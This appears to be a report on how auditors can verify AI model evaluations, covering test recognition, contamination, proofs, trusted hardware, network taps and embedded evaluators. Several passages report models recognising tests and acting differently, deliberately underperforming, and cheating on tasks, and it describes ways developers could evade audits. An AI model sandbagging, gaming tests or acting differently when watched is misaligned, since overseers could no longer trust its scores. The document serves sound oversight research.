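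An auditor without access to the training data can at least vary the test's format. If the model does much better when the same questions have no lettered options, or appear in an ordinary conversation, the original format may have triggered the poor answers.

### Poor elicitation and contaminated questions

A test may be weak even if the developer has hidden nothing. One common reason is poor *elicitation*, meaning the testers haven't got the model to perform at its best. They may have given it too few attempts, poor instructions or too little time to reason. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber test, for example, a larger token budget alone improved performance substantially. A proof that the test was run as agreed would be equally valid with either budget.

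The auditor should choose the instructions and budget, or at least try several before fixing the protocol. If the score is still rising at the highest budget tested, the auditor knows only that the model can do at least that well.

The model may also have seen the questions during training. In the running example, this would probably raise the score and make an honest developer more likely to fail. The danger is greater when the developer wants a high score, as in a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests. South and colleagues point out that a company could tune a model to such a test and then faithfully serve it. The model would pass every challenge and still be unsafe on other requests. Fresh questions help if they differ enough from the ones the developer trained on.

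### Models that recognise the test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises an evaluation. OpenAI published a study of this on 3 November 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen ran six models on a test of whether they respect warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

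| | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |
| Success at respecting warnings | 10.2–37.4 points lower than in real use | – |

The models did worse in the test, apparently because many of them misidentified its purpose. They succeeded 46.1% of the time overall, 61.3% when they correctly identified the test as being about warnings, and only 22.8% when they took it to be about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases only approximately matched real ones and that six models are a small sample.

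If OpenAI had supplied a perfect proof with these results, the proof would have certified 46.1%, which is correct for the test but too low for the situations the test was meant to represent.

A verified score can also understate what the model can do. Suppose the model in the running example can answer 640 questions, but recognises the test and deliberately gets 100 of them wrong. Those wrong answers are the true output of the committed weights, so every equation in the proof holds. An attestation or an exact rerun would confirm the same score of 540. Canaries would also match if the trusted party had put the questions to the model in the same form. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers such deliberate underperformance possible, whether a person instructs the model to do it or the model chooses to.

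Models have become good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, then asked 12 models to tell them apart. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would give 0.50. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. A model that can recognise a test may not act on that ability.

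Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34% when one added line in the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

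*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings from inside the model linked its awareness of the test to a concrete choice. Anthropic gave little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

An auditor can partly measure how recognizing a test changes a model's behavior by running the same questions with and without signs that they are a test. More realistic tests also help, but OpenAI warns that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may not be for the next. Its models can detect inconsistent tool responses even in simulations built from real conversations.

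For a model already in use, the auditor can compare test results with real conversations, as Hsu and Arnesen did. The developer could commit to its usage records, and a jointly generated random number could determine the sample. An unreleased model has no usage records to sample.

If the auditor can't tell how much the model's recognition of the test affected its score, it can certify that the developer ran the test correctly and decline to draw a conclusion about the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that at least one outside evaluator has done something similar, declining to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

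## Choosing a combination of checks for one audit

No single check covers every deviation, so an auditor has to combine several. The right combination depends on how far the developer might go. The three designs below all use the 1,000 questions and the limit of 600 correct answers from the running example. Most of their cost estimates are for a model with 32 billion parameters that reads and writes about 4,000 tokens per question. By extrapolation from Solberg's measurements, one run of the test would take about 1.5 GPU-hours and cost about $4.

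### A design for a passive developer

A passive developer will not falsify the score, so this design looks for mistakes.

1. Both sides sign a file with the hashes of the weights, code, settings and scoring rules.
2. The developer runs the test on its own machines and keeps a signed log of every run, crash and restart.
3. The auditor checks the hashes and the log, then recounts the score from the replies.
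4. The auditor picks 20 questions at random. A second team at the developer loads the weights afresh on another machine and runs those questions again.
5. The auditor retires the 1,000 questions, because the developer has seen them and may train on them.

Twenty reruns have a 95% chance of revealing any fault that affects at least 14% of the answers. Loading the wrong checkpoint or cutting off the last answer option would usually affect far more.

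The auditor has to trust the developer's staff, who carry out both the test and the reruns. The reruns add about eight cents to the $4, so nearly all the expense is staff time. No one has published a separate figure for staff time on a single test. The nearest comparison is an audit of a whole company at the lowest assurance level Brundage and colleagues describe, which costs $300,000–600,000.

An error that both teams share is the most likely to go undetected. For example, if the signed settings file leaves a hazard filter on by mistake, the model refuses many questions in both runs and the reruns match perfectly. Someone who read 50 of the replies would probably notice the problem.

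### A design for a covert developer

A covert developer will cheat if it expects to get away with it, so the reruns have to be outside its control and a mismatch has to have consequences.

1. The contract states the penalty, the evidence that triggers it and the procedure for a disputed mismatch.
2. The developer commits to the weights, code and settings. The two sides then draw the questions and the sampling seeds together.
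3. Before the developer sees the questions, a cloud company with no stake in the result runs ten of them on the committed model inside a TEE. The auditor keeps these answers as canaries.
4. The developer runs the whole test on its own machines, commits to all 1,000 records and hands over the replies.
5. The auditor opens the answer key, scores the replies and compares the canaries. A joint random number then picks 134 of the answers marked wrong, and the cloud company repeats those runs in the TEE.

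The number 134 comes from the hardest case, where the true score is 600 and the developer has to change only one answer. The developer would then report 401 wrong answers, and rerunning 134 of them would expose the change 33.4% of the time. That is just enough to deter cheating in the earlier example, where only one exposed cheat in five pays the penalty. The 134 reruns cost about 50 cents.

Ten canaries add little to the chance of detection. But because they are reruns done in advance, they still work if the developer withdraws its weights after handing over the replies.

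Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a mismatch alone does not show whether the cause was cheating, a memory error or a fault in the checking software. The penalty deters a developer less if it expects to pass off cheating as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the auditor treats every fault as fraud. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what false alarms look like, and agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice.

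For a short test, the parties could instead run all 1,000 questions in the TEE and reserve sampling for long agent tests or models too large for one attested machine.

Both sides have to trust the cloud company and the chip maker, and the auditor also has to trust a court or regulator to impose the penalty. The computing costs about $5, while the corresponding company audit, at the second assurance level, costs $1 million or more.

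The developer's safest way to cheat is to commit to a checkpoint that it knows is weak on hazardous biology. The canaries and reruns would confirm the low score, and no signed record would contradict it.

### A design for a malicious developer

Because a penalty does not deter a malicious developer, the auditor checks every answer and also checks which model customers receive.

1. The auditor supplies the program that runs the model, and independent experts review the proof software.
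2. The developer commits to the model it will release. The two sides draw the questions and seeds together, with the developer revealing its random number first.
3. The developer enters each numbered run in a public log. A missing result counts as 1,000 correct answers.
4. The developer proves every answer, and a question without a valid proof counts as correct.
5. After the release, the auditor picks 299 replies to customers and challenges the developer to prove that the audited model produced them.

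For one-letter answers, FlashProve could supply the proofs while keeping the weights secret. On the 400-billion-parameter model that Anthropic used, the commitment and the 1,000 proofs would take about 3.3 GPU-hours, and the 299 challenges would take another 50 minutes. At an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, the total is about $20. Serving customers the integer version of the model would cost more, because it needed 1.7 times as many GPUs in Solberg's tests. The service would also have to pick the most likely token every time, since FlashProve's default proofs do not cover random sampling.

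If the model reasons before it answers, none of the working systems described earlier both hides the weights and strictly checks every token. The parties would then need to run the test at a site they control jointly. Nobody has published a price for such a site, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that audits at their highest level would cost perhaps several million dollars a year.

With proofs, the auditor has to trust only the mathematics and the experts who reviewed the software. At a joint site, each side relies on its own guards and equipment.

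A developer could still train the released model to fail multiple-choice questions about pathogens. The weights would be the same in the test and in use, so every proof and every challenge would succeed.

### A joint site with network taps

In a working draft, Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes in detail how a jointly monitored site could work under an agreement between rival states. The developer's side is a government and its companies, and the auditor's side is a rival government that would like to steal the models. Cankaya assumes that both sides are covert.

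The system first records everything, then checks a random part of it.

1. *Network taps copy the traffic.* The AI servers stand in closed units of perhaps a few hundred chips. All data entering or leaving a unit pass through a tap, a device that copies network traffic. The tap hashes the data in small groups without interpreting them. Its functions are fixed in hardware, so it offers attackers very little to exploit.
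2. *Signed hashes leave the site.* A splitter made of fused glass fibres gives both sides the same signal. The developer recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so it would notice if the tap sent anything else. It also converts the signal from light to electricity and back and changes the timing, which removes any message hidden in the light.
3. *The developer keeps the original data.* It also writes a list of what each stretch of traffic contains, such as the reply to question 417.
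4. *The auditor issues random challenges.* It can do this months later, through a link that carries data in only one direction.
5. *The developer enters the chosen data into a secure evaluation environment.* This is an isolated room in its own data centre with at least three small computer clusters. The developer trusts one, the auditor trusts another and a third party trusts the third. Each cluster compares the data with the hashes, repeats the computation and checks whether it followed the rules.
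6. *The clusters compare their verdicts.* A result leaves the room only if they agree, and by default it contains little more than the hashes that the auditor challenged.

A cluster may need fast AI chips that its owner does not trust. In that case, a small trusted device gives the chips the inputs of a computation but not the result that the developer claimed, so a compromised chip cannot simply return that result.

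If the developer cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the challenge outright. If a computation gives a different result or the clusters disagree, this leads to an investigation. The auditor's cluster could cause disagreements on purpose, since each one reveals one bit of information. The parties therefore need to limit how many they tolerate.

In the running example, a secret fifth run at such a site would leave hashes that the developer would have to explain. A developer that cheated would also have to anticipate future methods of analysis, because the auditor can re-examine old records with better software.

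Cankaya would replace the evaluation room with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical. Cankaya also calculates what random sampling could achieve with zkLLM, one of the older proof systems. In the example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles 17 billion requests a day with a 13-billion-parameter model, and 100 more GPUs could prove about 11,000 of those requests, chosen at random. If none failed, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

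That is a strong result for a treaty about large-scale use, but 0.028% of 17 billion daily requests is still nearly five million. A falsified test of 1,000 questions would almost certainly go unnoticed in such a sample, so the auditor has to challenge the test records separately.

### Which parts exist

Many of the components, including network taps, fibre splitters and one-way links, are ordinary products. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps. Cankaya cites the operator of the Frankfurt exchange, which uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic. The evaluation room has a precedent in nuclear arms control devices that analyse radiation from a warhead and show inspectors only a yes or no.

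Nobody has assembled the whole system or let experts attack it. Researchers have built a programmable switch that removes hidden signals from network traffic, but not the fixed-hardware version that a treaty would probably need. Cankaya's program for exact reruns works on a small language model and is not yet optimised for speed. Open questions include how to install and power the equipment securely, and how to stop the servers from sending data past the taps by radio or through the power lines.

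Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are targets rather than estimates.

### The six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, covers a wider range of methods. It describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it would expose a violation | Main weakness | Current state |
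|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Attackers can probably break them, and repairs may require new chips | On sale, but probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | The traffic does not fit the declared work | Taps outside the servers miss much of the traffic between chips | Simple taps exist; the analysis is unfinished |
| Analog sensors | Power use or heat does not fit the declared work | Imprecise | The analysis is unfinished |
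| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | A small, loyal group may stay silent | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Employees' accounts contradict each other | People may lie convincingly | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal violations | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | In use for other purposes |

The two proposals differ most on chips. Baker and colleagues think built-in security features could eventually give the most precise view of what a chip did. They also warn that researchers, some working alone on small budgets, have repeatedly broken such features. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Cankaya recommends that the field largely give up on chips that both rivals trust, and argues that in three decades arms-control researchers built only the simplest electronics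 of this kind.

Baker and colleagues also cover a problem that Cankaya's taps cannot solve, which is a data centre that the auditor doesn't know about. They divide verification into four tasks:

- confirm that declared work took place as described;
- confirm that it followed the rules;
- look for undeclared work in known data centres;
- look for hidden data centres.

A developer that cheats will choose the method the auditor is least likely to catch, so the whole system is only about as strong as its defence against that method. Suppose the auditor would catch a false score 99% of the time but an undeclared run only 20% of the time. Better proofs of the score would not help, because the developer would use an undeclared run instead. Adding a whistleblower programme with an independent 30% chance of exposing the run would raise the chance of catching it to 44%.

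### The case for people inside the company

A proof of 1,000 answers covers only what the parties thought to specify. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a company by one component, because risk also depends on its computing hardware, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions. An embedded evaluator can investigate unexpected findings in any of these areas. According to ITPro, OpenAI says its assessors may get access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk with engineers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* adds that assessors could use such access to find out whether an incident was an isolated failure or part of a wider problem.

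Narrow tests also generalise poorly. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested. More rigorous proof that a test was run correctly would not make its results apply more widely.

### The case for technical evidence

Anyone can check a proof or a signed log, including a foreign government or a regulator years later. But evidence from embedded evaluators usually reaches the public only through a report, whose contents the company may influence. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

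According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over embedded evaluators' publications as late as 5 October 2026, fearing that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it does not seek approval of full reports, only the right to redact confidential information.

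The developer's employees may also come under pressure. thezvi writes that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately with an outside safety group. All three say the new terms for embedded assessors make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. thezvi argues that, justified or not, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking to assessors.

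An evaluator who works in the developer's office can still have narrow access. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

### What the evidence supports

No published experiment appears to have tested both approaches on the same falsified audit, so the comparison rests on separate cases.

METR's work on the Hugging Face incident supports including people in an audit. The team's questions about the data led to more visits and a much larger set of transcripts. A proof about a fixed set of records would not have prompted those questions. METR also noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks, which a valid proof of its score would not have revealed.

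The Hugging Face investigation also shows where people need technical help. METR had to take OpenAI's word that nobody had redacted the transcripts. A commitment to the transcripts, made when the agents ran, would have let METR check this itself. Attestation exposed all the tampering in the guardrail trials by Jin and colleagues, but those alterations were simple. Nobody has yet tested commitments or attestation in a real audit against a company determined to deceive.

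On this evidence, people are better than technical checks at finding problems nobody specified in advance, but worse at showing that a specified record is genuine. A company that might be careless would probably learn more from an embedded team than from a proof. A rival state would have little reason to trust the team's report, so it would need evidence it can check for itself.

### How people and technical checks support each other

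Technical checks are harder to defeat when many people would know about the attempt. Baker and colleagues point out that a state trying to bypass a chip's security would need staff to find a flaw, tamper with the hardware or change the design. One of their interviewees, who has worked in chip manufacturing, said many employees would normally learn of a design change. Any of those employees could report it. This protection may weaken as AI takes over more of the work. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but future models may need far fewer people.

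Technical records can help evaluators publish what they learn. If OpenAI had committed to its test records beforehand and Apollo Research could open the relevant ones, Apollo could verify what an employee had told it and publish the finding without OpenAI's confirmation.

Baker and colleagues also propose letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared to the auditor, and letting them meet the auditor regularly in person. In the running example, the developer might run the test five times on machines not monitored by a tap and enter only four runs in the public log. The proofs of those four runs would all be valid, but an engineer who remembered the fifth could see that it was missing from the log and tell the auditor.
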